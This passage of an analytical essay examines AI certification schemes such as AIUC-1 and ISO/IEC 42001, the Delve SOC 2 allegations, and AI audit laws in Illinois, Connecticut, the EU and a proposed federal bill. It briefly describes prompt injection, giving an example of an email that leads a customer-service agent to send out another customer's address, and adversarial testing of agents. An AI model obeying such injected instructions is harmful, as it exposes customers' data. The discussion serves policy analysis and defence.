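AI vendors choose and pay their certifiers, much as bond issuers do with rating agencies. If a law or an insurance policy rewards certification, buyers may also prefer a certificate that is easy to get. A hospital that needs a certified product to qualify for cheaper insurance could favor a lenient certifier, especially if patients would bear most of the harm, just as an insurer that needs BBB-rated bonds could favor a lenient rating agency.

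AI certification also shares some of the features that made CDOs harder to rate than corporate bonds. The products are new, some vendors are very large clients, and a vendor can adjust its documents or its product until it just passes.

The comparison is weaker for measuring errors, because AI has no event like a missed payment that everyone recognises and somebody records. People can disagree about whether a hiring tool's rejection of a qualified applicant is a failure. Credit ratings also place very different borrowers on one scale of default risk, but no common scale of danger covers both brain-scan software and a customer-service chatbot.

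Having too few cases would also make it hard to judge AI certifiers. Becker and Milbourn had about 18,700 yearly ratings of companies, of which about 1%, or roughly 190, preceded a default three years later. If 200 AI products held a certificate and 1% of them caused serious harm, researchers would have only two cases, too few to tell a good certifier from a bad one.

Bond investors can also check a rating against market prices. Yields on public bonds change as the bonds trade, and a yield that looks too high for the rating is a warning. Egan-Jones could likewise rate a company without being hired by it. Outsiders can't independently check an AI model that a vendor supplies only to selected customers under a contract that forbids testing.

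## What do today's AI certificates attest, and how have they held up?

Buyers who can't test an AI product themselves can consult a growing range of certificates. The most established, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Two American health care accreditors have also added AI programmes. The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026, and URAC accredits organisations that develop or use AI in health care.

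Two younger companies examine the AI system itself, and both also sell insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up whose standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Armilla AI sells AI liability insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London market, and every policy includes a certification of the insured system.

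| Scheme | Standard setter | Certifier | Who approves the certifier | Who pays | What is examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Firms such as Schellman, BSI and A-LIGN | ANAB, UKAS and similar bodies, if the certifier seeks accreditation | Vendor | Management system; valid for three years with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside contributors | AIUC, using evidence from an outside auditor | Nobody; AIUC approves the auditors | Vendor | Agents the vendor selects, and the controls around them; yearly audit, quarterly retests |
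| Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare | Joint Commission, building on CHAI's work | Joint Commission | No approval required | Hospital | The hospital's use of AI |
| URAC | URAC | URAC | No approval required | Applicant | The applicant's development or use of AI in health care |
| Armilla | Armilla | Armilla | No approval required | Insured company | The insured AI system |

The Joint Commission's certificate covers hospitals, not the AI products they buy. Suppose two hospitals use the same brain-scan software and only one checks which bleeds the software missed. The certificate might help a patient tell the hospitals apart, but it can't help either hospital choose between that software and a rival product. Medicare's supervision of the Joint Commission offers little reassurance here, because it concerns the conditions for Medicare payment, and the AI certificate isn't one of them. URAC's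 programme comes closer to assessing the product when the applicant is a developer, but it still accredits an organisation.

In Britain, BSI reports that hundreds of firms offer AI assurance services and that many of them also develop AI, which raises concerns about their independence. A developer that assures other companies' products may be judging a competitor or a customer. BSI has a commercial reason to point this out, since it sells certification and doesn't develop AI models.

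Well-known companies with AIUC-1 certificates include Lovable and Cursor, which sell AI coding tools, and KPMG, the first Big Four accounting firm to get one (CFO Dive). The audit software company Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to be certified. In November the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first is easy in categories this narrow, but the announcements suggest that AIUC-1 certificates are still rare enough to be news.

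### How AIUC examines an agent

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains that the controls cover risks that existing certificates do not. One is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an email might tell a customer-service agent to send back another customer's address, and a badly protected agent would do it.

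The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC collects the vendor's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, identifies gaps, and helps the vendor close them. AIUC tests the agents by trying to make them misbehave, while an outside auditor gathers evidence about the vendor's controls and writes a report. AIUC then issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit takes place once a year.

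According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to conduct AIUC-1 audits, the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. This makes AIUC-1 more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 in an important respect, because an auditor needs the logs to check whether an agent has obeyed a policy against sending one customer's data to another.

Schellman (2026), the first approved auditor, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG's product, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests for prompt injection, hallucination, content safety and other risks. The tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reported.

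Nine hundred tests can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. If a type of attack succeeded once in 300 attempts, 900 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. If it succeeded once in 3,000 attempts, they would all fail about 74% of the time. An attacker with a simple script could make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon. KPMG's tests also covered several risks, so each risk got only a fraction of the 900.

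The quarterly retests are one of the scheme's best features, since products change quickly and most certifiers return only once a year. But a vendor that updates its agent weekly will still release about a dozen versions between tests. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. Buyers should probably also ask which version of the standard the auditor used, because AIUC updates it quarterly.

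Some controls don't require a test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes controls that a vendor can either implement or document, similar to the documentation clause in the earlier brain-scan example. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society controls, because documentation alone can satisfy some of the ones that depend on judgement. A single certificate may therefore combine strong evidence about prompt injection with little more than paperwork about harm to outsiders.

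### What the vendor leaves out of scope

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit. Zeltser notes that the vendor has similar discretion over the tools, data flows and setting that the examination covers.

An agent's danger depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. Suppose a vendor gets a customer-service agent certified when it can only look up orders. An attacker who tricks it might learn what somebody bought. If the vendor later connects the agent to the payment system to issue refunds, the same trick could let the attacker steal money. The underlying AI model may be identical in both cases, and a customer who sees only the agent's name beside the certification badge won't know that AIUC tested it before it could issue refunds.

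The Cloud Security Alliance says that companies with several agents typically begin with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. That order makes sense for reducing risk. But AIUC-1 also lets a vendor begin with the agent most likely to pass, which would be the better choice for a vendor that mainly wants a badge for its website.

Companies tend to claim more in their announcements than the evidence supports. KPMG presented itself as the first Big Four firm with a certified AI capability, but the certificate covers one product. Fieldguide wrote that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The tests can show only that the agents withstood the attacks used on the days they were tested. That is still better evidence than ServiceNow had when it made a similar claim about its products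 based on a management-system certificate.

### Who checks AIUC and its auditors?

Descriptions of AIUC-1 differ on whether an outside body accredits its auditors. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki, names ANAB as the accreditation body. Zeltser writes that AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

The auditors' own announcements support Zeltser. Schellman calls itself the "first accredited auditor" for AIUC-1 in its headline, but in the text it uses "authorized auditor" and mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, which audits operational controls for AIUC-1, lists its three ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations among the reasons to hire it for AIUC-1 work. A quick reader could easily assume those accreditations apply to both standards. ANAB's approval may well indicate that an audit firm is generally competent, but it doesn't mean ANAB has checked the firm's AIUC-1 audits.

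AIUC therefore writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser reports critic Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings paid for by issuers. AIUC itself modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's chief executive.

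AIUC also helps vendors close gaps, which adds another conflict of interest. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 tries to prevent such conflicts by barring certifiers from advising their clients. AIUC's help may well make agents safer, but if its staff prepare a vendor for the same scenarios they later test, a pass may show only that the vendor learned the test. AIUC could reduce both problems by having separate staff run the tests and keeping some scenarios secret from the vendor until testing.

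One advantage of AIUC running all the technical tests is that a vendor can't shop around for an easier one. Strausz's model suggests that a monopoly also has more to lose by lying. But the vendor still picks its auditor, and Zeltser worries that auditors competing for repeat business will look less closely at the evidence.

People who buy AI agents also advise AIUC on the standard. Its consortium of corporate security chiefs grew from more than 60 members in February 2026, according to Schellman, to more than 250 by August, according to KPMG. Buyers have less reason than vendors to want a lenient standard, so their advice offers some protection against the kind of capture that critics fear at ISO. But a security chief's job is to protect the company, and the group has no obvious representative for people outside it whom an agent might harm.

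### How much does AIUC lose when a certified agent fails?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that safer agents could get better terms, much as cars with airbags do. He also pointed out that Toyota doesn't run the crash tests on its own cars.

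Crash tests are a good precedent for insurers improving safety, but a poor one for AIUC's business model. American car insurers fund an institute that tests cars, and carmakers don't hire it, whereas AI vendors hire AIUC.

The founders' argument also depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. Its first policy for an AI agent went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the policy. According to Goldman's article, AIUC works with insurance partners, but the article gives no figure for AIUC's share of losses.

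A Lloyd's syndicate, a group of investors who underwrite insurance together, bears the risk on Armilla's policies, according to AgentInsured's *Lloyd's London market AI insurance capacity 2026*. Armilla tests the AI system and agrees to the policy, and the syndicate pays the claims. If AIUC has a similar arrangement, an agent's failure may cost AIUC very little directly.

Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 in fees and commission from certifying and insuring an agent, and that an unsafe agent leads to $80,000 more in claims than a safe one. If AIUC paid every claim itself, passing the unsafe agent would leave it $30,000 worse off than turning the vendor away. If other insurers paid 90% of the claims, AIUC would pay $8,000 of the extra claims and come out $42,000 ahead. With these figures, AIUC would lose money by passing the unsafe agent only if it bore more than 62.5% of the losses.

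That calculation leaves out how the other insurers might respond. They see every claim, and they can stop working with a certifier if the agents it certifies keep failing. AgentInsured notes that a syndicate can audit the underwriting decisions made on its behalf. A few insurers that pay for the failures are much more likely to notice a lax certifier than thousands of buyers who each own one product. So AIUC could have a strong reason to be careful even if it bears none of the losses, provided its insurers watch the results and can take their business elsewhere.

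Insurance does less for people whose losses never become claims, such as job applicants who don't learn that an agent wrongly rejected them. If the vendor holds a certificate but buys no insurance, the incentive disappears. The founders' reply is therefore most convincing for data leaks and financial losses at large companies, the failures their first policy covers.

AIUC-1 may soon become more closely tied to ordinary auditing. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is being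 piloted, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the controls a company uses to protect its systems and data. American technology companies need one to sell to most large customers. These accountants must follow the AICPA's independence rules, so the partnership could add some discipline that doesn't depend on AIUC. But SOC 2 had itself faced serious allegations earlier in 2026.

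### The Delve allegations

On 18 March 2026, an anonymous account called Deepdelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of faking the evidence behind its customers' security reports. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It took part in the start-up programme Y Combinator and soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

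Compliance software normally collects evidence from a customer, such as security settings and staff training records. An independent accounting firm then decides what to test, examines the evidence and reaches its own conclusions. Deepdelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the compliance software vendor Delve wrote the tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that audit firms simply signed them. Deepdelver also alleges that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

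Some similarity between the reports would be innocent, because small software companies often rent the same cloud services and adopt the same standard policies, and auditors reuse their own wording. Identical findings about events that should differ, such as security incidents or staff departures, would be much harder to explain. The most serious claim is therefore that the conclusions existed before the examination, because a report produced that way would not be an audit even if it were accurate.

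Deepdelver, who worked for one of Delve's customers, also describes buying and using the product:

- Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report and came down to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere. For that price it added ISO 27001, an information security certificate, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if everything else had been free, the testers would have earned at most $30 an hour.
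- Delve's software supplied finished minutes of board meetings that had not happened, three made-up security incidents and ten standard risks. The customer only had to accept them.
- The customer could publish a page describing its security before doing any work. The page claimed that it had carried out a penetration test and practised recovering lost data, and it had done neither.
- Delve told the customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit.

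Taken literally, the last claim would be a warning even without fraud. If every client passes, secure and insecure companies pass at the same rate, so the multiplier from the first section is 1 and a buyer learns nothing about security from the report.

The customer was also partly at fault. Deepdelver writes that the company knew some of the policies it adopted were false, but used them anyway because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It wanted a report that would help it close sales, and Delve offered one quickly and cheaply. Deepdelver and other customers began to investigate only after several hundred customers learned by email that Delve had accidentally left confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. If the allegations are true, buyers had been relying on worthless reports until then.

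Delve denied the allegations when customers first raised them and, according to Deepdelver, blamed jealous competitors. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company did not respond to Inc. magazine's request for comment. Delve later said that its templates for documents such as board minutes were only "starting points". TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that it removed audit firms that didn't meet its standards and offered active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Co-founder Karun Kaushik apologised to customers and said the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Y Combinator quietly dropped Delve.

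This account comes from an anonymous customer with a clear grievance, not from a court or regulator. But Deepdelver linked to copies of the leaked reports, which other people could examine. Delve's decision to replace auditors and offer new audits suggests that some of the old audits were poor. It doesn't settle whether Delve deliberately deceived anyone, a much more serious charge.

The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work, identify risks in SOC 2 audits. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by mid-January. Better criteria would not fix the problem Deepdelver describes, because an auditor who signs a finished report without checking it can ignore any criteria. Peer reviewers could catch this by checking the evidence themselves, for example by asking a customer's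 directors whether the board meeting took place.

### What the LiteLLM malware can't show

Delve drew further attention in March 2026, when attackers got malware into LiteLLM, a program that developers use to connect their software to different AI models. LiteLLM had obtained security certificates through Delve, but this does not show that a proper audit would have prevented the attack.

But attackers also break into companies whose auditors did honest work. A SOC 2 audit checks whether a company has certain controls and follows them, and no set of controls stops every attack. Suppose that 4% of companies without a real audit suffer a serious breach each year, and that a real audit reduces this to 3%. We should then expect 20 breaches a year among 500 companies with fake reports and 15 among 500 with honest ones. We can't tell from one breach at one company which group it came from, or whether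 the audits did any good.

These certificates covered the protection of systems and data, not AI safety. A company can keep its data secure while selling an AI product that gives dangerous advice. The Delve case is more useful as an example of how certification can fail. If the allegations are right, the company that prepared the evidence also wrote the auditors' conclusions, the auditors only signed them, and customers had little reason to complain because they got what they paid for. An AI certificate based mainly on documents could fail in the same way.

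AIUC-1's technical tests offer some protection against fabricated paperwork, because fake board minutes don't help an agent resist prompt injection. For example, Lovable, which Deepdelver names as a Delve customer, also holds an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC's tests of Lovable's agent are separate evidence, whatever the quality of its SOC 2 report. AIUC-1's documentary controls don't offer the same protection, because they depend on the auditor checking whether the paperwork is accurate.

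### Clean results and later incidents

Certified companies have mostly published good news about their examinations, as IBM, AWS and KPMG did. But a lax certifier could report the same results for a bad product as a strict one would for a good product. Companies also choose what to announce. If an agent fails AIUC's tests, its vendor can fix it and try again, or give up, and probably won't publicize the failure either way.

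Figures on refusals and failed retests would be more informative. If AIUC reported that it had examined 200 agents, refused 30 and found serious new problems in 20 of the rest at the next quarterly test, buyers could begin to see how much the first examination catches and how quickly a certificate goes out of date. These figures would still come from AIUC, and a certifier that wanted to look reliable could run easy retests, so retests by another laboratory would be more convincing.

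Evidence about how certified products perform in use would be better still. AIUC and Armilla are unusually well placed to collect it, because an insurer that pays for a failure learns when it happened, what it cost and which system caused it. They could use their claims data to check whether agents that barely passed their examinations went on to cause more losses than agents that passed easily. If so, the tests would be measuring something real. The comparison would be weaker evidence about certification as a whole unless it also included similar agents without a certificate, most of which will be insured elsewhere, if at all.

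For now, buyers have to judge AI certificates mainly by how the examination works. Zeltser says AIUC-1 is just beginning the scrutiny through which certifications earn credibility. AIUC-1 gives a buyer better evidence about a specific agent than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because somebody has attacked the agent and looked at its logs. ISO/IEC 42001 has better safeguards around the certifier, because an accreditation body can inspect the certifier and the rules forbid it to advise its clients. Zeltser's recommendation that buyers look for both certificates seems reasonable, but a vendor may have obtained both from the same firm, since Schellman offers ISO/IEC 42001 certification and AIUC-1 audits in one suite of services.

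## How do laws turn private certificates into legal protection?

A vendor without an AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose some sales, but it breaks no law. Once a law attaches consequences to a certificate, vendors have a reason to get one even if no customer trusts it.

The weakest legal effect is *admissible evidence*. A vendor that is sued can show the certificate in court, and the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves. A *presumption of compliance* requires the court or regulator to assume that the vendor met its legal duties until somebody proves otherwise. A *shield from liability* defeats the claim, usually with exceptions for fraud or recklessness. The strongest effect is *permission to sell*, where nobody may market the product without the certificate. Medicare's deeming of accredited hospitals as compliant is a mild form, because a hospital can ask a state agency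 to inspect it instead.

Suppose that a vendor's brain-scan software misses too many bleeds. The vendor expects to earn $20 million from it, and to face lawsuits that would cost $10 million if it lost them all. The chances of losing in this table are invented, but they show how the value of a certificate can rise:

| What the law gives a certified vendor | Share of lawsuits lost | Expected legal costs | Value of the certificate |
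|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $5 million | – |
| Admissible evidence | 45% | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Presumption of compliance | 30% | $3 million | $2 million |
| Shield from liability | 5% | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Permission to sell | 50% | $5 million | $15 million |

A vendor gets the same legal benefit from any certificate the law recognises, so it has no reason to pick a strict certifier. The more the certificate is worth, the longer an unsafe vendor will look for a lenient certifier and the more it will pay one.

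Protection from lawsuits also tends to attract unsafe vendors more than safe ones. The vendor of a safe product that caused a tenth as many lawsuits would gain only $450,000 from this protection. If certification cost $1 million, only the unsafe vendor would buy it to avoid lawsuits. Permission to sell doesn't have this problem, because a safe vendor needs it as much as an unsafe one.

A shield can also hide a certifier's mistakes. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, which is one way outsiders learn that a certifier should have caught a defect. In the earlier example, a certifier that passed an unsafe product had a 2% chance of exposure. If a shield deterred half of the lawsuits that would have exposed it, that chance would fall to 1% at the same time as the client became more valuable to the certifier.

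Legislators still have a good reason to reward vendors for certification, since few will volunteer for a demanding examination without a reward. A state that offers a valuable reward can also insist on a strict examination in return. The risk of lax examinations is greatest when a law offers a large reward but lets certifiers who compete for vendors' business decide how strict to be.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

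Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it can be sold. Under the Act as enacted in 2024, most providers carry out this check themselves. A company that sells software for hiring or credit scoring uses a procedure called *internal control*, which doesn't require an outside body to examine the product. The company reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

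Products that already needed an outside examination still need one. For example, brain-scan software would normally go to a notified body as a medical device, and that body would also check the AI requirements.

Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, have a special rule. Their provider can use internal control only if it has fully applied *harmonised standards* (European standards the Commission has accepted for the Act) or the Commission's own substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body must examine the system. Publishing a standard can therefore allow providers to avoid outside examination. That might be reasonable if the standard set error rates that anyone could check, but it would be worrying if it let each provider choose its own acceptable level of risk, as the draft standard on risk management does.

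Following a harmonised standard also gives the provider a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers only quality management, so a provider that follows it still has to show that its product is accurate enough and that the remaining risks are acceptable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption, because the Commission rejected that standard for this purpose.

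The EU thus grants a strong legal benefit, often without any certifier whom a vendor could pressure. An unsafe product can still get through because the standard is lenient or because the provider assesses its own product too generously. The main protection comes afterwards from national authorities, which can challenge a provider's declaration and act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These powers are useful only if authorities test products themselves. New York City could check employers' hiring audits, but it missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations, so its authorities have no comparable enforcement record yet.

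### Illinois audits developers against their own plans

Illinois has gone further than the EU in requiring an outside examiner, but its audits have a narrower scope. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as very similar to earlier laws in California and New York, except that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits.

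The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that from January 2028 such a company must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks as certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

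The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a complete rewrite of the bill from May, sets out the detailed audit terms. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and an auditor that loses the work has few other potential clients because few companies are large enough to need this audit.

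The amendment requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity, risks from using its models internally, and the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set those thresholds.

Suppose Developer A promises not to release a model that completes more than 10% of a set of test cyberattacks, then releases one that completes 12%. Developer B sets its limit at 50% and releases a model that completes 40%. An honest auditor should report a deviation by A and none by B, although B's model completed more than three times as many attacks. A better auditor would report the same findings. A could also avoid a reported deviation next year by raising its limit to 20%.

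This kind of *compliance audit* is still useful. If A makes a material change to its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see that it has loosened its threshold and ask why. They can also compare A's threshold with B's. The audit gives them some assurance that the companies do what their published plans describe, which nobody could learn from the plans alone. The audit also covers the amendment's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who finds that a developer has understated its own test results should report it, even if the developer followed its framework.

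Passing the audit gives a developer no legal presumption in its favor and no protection from liability. A bad report could be costly, however, because the developer must send a copy to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in scope, so bad publicity may matter more. Either risk gives a developer some reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

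The attorney general may not see the most serious findings. Under the amendment, developers can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the state receives the redacted version. Developers must describe and justify what they remove, but they could legitimately redact a serious weakness in their own security.

### Connecticut lets verifiers propose the level of safety

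Connecticut's pilot programme requires more of the examiner and gives the vendor a small reward. The state will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models. The programme runs from July 2027 to June 2030.

Accounts of the pilot differ on its bill number and date, probably because two acts mention it. The governor signed Senate Bill 5 (Public Act 26-15) on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) attributes the pilot to House Bill 5222 (Public Act 26-100), which the governor signed on 2 June, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The terms described here come from section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026).

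An organisation that wants to become a verifier must list the risks it will check. For each risk, it proposes a definition of acceptable risk, measurable outcomes, target levels and the data behind them. A verifier of brain-scan software might propose, for example, that hospitals later confirm no more than two missed bleeds per 100. This is a better starting point than ISO/IEC 42001 because the verifier has to commit to a real-world result, and someone other than the vendor sets the target.

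But the five verifiers may compete for the same vendors. If one proposes a limit of two missed bleeds per 100 and another proposes ten, a vendor whose software misses eight can choose the second and pass. The Department of Consumer Protection can prevent this by rejecting the lenient proposal or by writing a minimum standard into its agreement with each verifier. It will need people who can judge whether a limit of ten is lenient, and it must run the programme "within available appropriations", with no guarantee of extra money.

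The legal benefit for vendors is deliberately narrow. A vendor can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage and the case concerns a risk within the scope the state approved. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, or in a private discrimination suit that involves neither injury nor property damage. A rejected job applicant bringing such a suit therefore wouldn't have to overcome that evidence.

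Because the verification is only evidence, the other side can attack it. A patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the verifier would have passed software that missed one bleed in ten. A lenient verification might then do the vendor more harm than good. A full shield would end the case before the jury heard that argument.

The legal benefit may be too small to attract vendors. Without the act, a company accused of negligence could probably still have offered a certificate as evidence of care. The act makes that more certain for verified vendors but limits where they can use the evidence. The pilot places no such limits on a vendor with an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

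An exception to the evidence rule could also cause trouble. The act withdraws the rule from a vendor that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make corrections the verifier required. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) interprets this as keeping the vendor's verification out of court. But much of the rule limits how the verification can be used, so a vendor's lawyer could argue that withdrawing the rule removes those limits too.

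The state can suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the type of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. Requiring a deficiency is sensible because even a good verifier will sometimes pass a product that later hurts someone. But the state doesn't have to act, and it can do so only if it learns of the harm. Verifiers must send it data and an annual report, but they also have the most to lose from reporting harm.

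The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, using criteria that a University of Connecticut institute develops. That leaves at most 18 months of results, and fewer if approving the verifiers takes time. The criteria may include whether the programme met its targets for preventing harm, but the act doesn't require anyone to re-examine a sample of verified models or compare them with unverified ones. If nobody does either, the department could count participants and satisfied vendors without learning whether the verifiers could tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

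### The shields that Connecticut and California rejected

An earlier version of Connecticut's bill offered a stronger reward. Its *safe harbor* would have given AI users certain protections under the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws if they followed an approved programme's guidelines, according to an analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). It would also have given them a chance to fix violations. The Senate removed the safe harbor in April and added the pilot.

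California's Senate Bill 813 would have protected developers from tort claims, which are lawsuits over alleged harm. According to AI Frontiers, a developer would have earned this protection by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit that has written model legislation of this kind, backed the bill. It failed this session, but AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return.

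Supporters argue that private verifiers know more about AI than legislators do and can update their standards faster. If that's right, a liability shield could be a fair exchange. A developer that met a demanding standard would get some legal certainty, and the public would get safer models than lawsuits alone could produce, since lawsuits come only after the harm.

The exchange works only if the standard is demanding, and a liability shield makes that harder to ensure. The attorney general could have refused to accredit a plainly incompetent private organisation. But if an accredited organisation later became lenient, people harmed by the developers it certified would have lost their right to damages. Claims for damages are also one of the best ways to reveal such leniency, so the problem would have been harder to detect. Connecticut's weaker reward is easier to justify while nobody knows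 how often AI verifiers are wrong.

### Compliance and adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. It is still worth studying because it includes both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment of whether a developer's plan is good enough.

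The federal compliance audit would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Much of the wording matches the Illinois amendment, including the rules on financial interests and payment. The auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, but the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If the department used those requirements to cap developers' thresholds, the audit would become much more informative.

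Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Developer B could no longer pass just by staying below its 50% threshold, because the IVO would have to judge whether the threshold itself was safe.

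Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits. An IVO that estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would count the risk as $1 billion and pass the model, while one that estimates a 1-in-10 chance would count it as $100 billion and fail the model. There is no long record of AI disasters to check either estimate against. Developers would choose among the licensed IVOs, so they would have good reason to find out in advance which ones were optimistic.

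A developer can also pass the test without taking cheap precautions. If the benefits are $50 billion and the expected harm is $10 billion, the model passes, even if a $10 million safeguard would remove most of that harm. An IVO could still recommend the safeguard, but the definition of acceptable risk wouldn't require it.

Several features would make it harder to bury a bad assessment:

- The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording of a finished report before the government saw it.
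- If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.
- The department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. That comes closer to a back-check than anything in the Illinois or Connecticut laws, but the bill would not require a single one.
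- The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

The licence rule gives IVOs a direct reason to report weaknesses. It could also encourage them to list every possible weakness, so that they can later show they reported the one that mattered. Rating agencies gave more false warnings after the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to more liability. If IVOs did the same, developers might learn to ignore their warnings.

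The bill would remove most of the IVOs' liability. Someone who suffered loss from a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In the earlier example, a certifier with a $200,000 client stood to lose $5 million if exposed. If $3 million of that came from legal claims that the bill would bar, the break-even chance of exposure would rise from 4% to 10%. Without immunity, though, a single disaster could leave an IVO owing many times its assets, and competent organisations might refuse the work. Capping damages instead would have kept some of the deterrent.

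A favourable assessment would not give developers such immunity. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as failing to hire an IVO or denying it access, but none for having an inadequate framework. A developer that received a bad assessment could keep selling its model unless Commerce stopped it through an emergency order or its new rules. This limits both the pressure on IVOs to give a pass and what a strict IVO can achieve.

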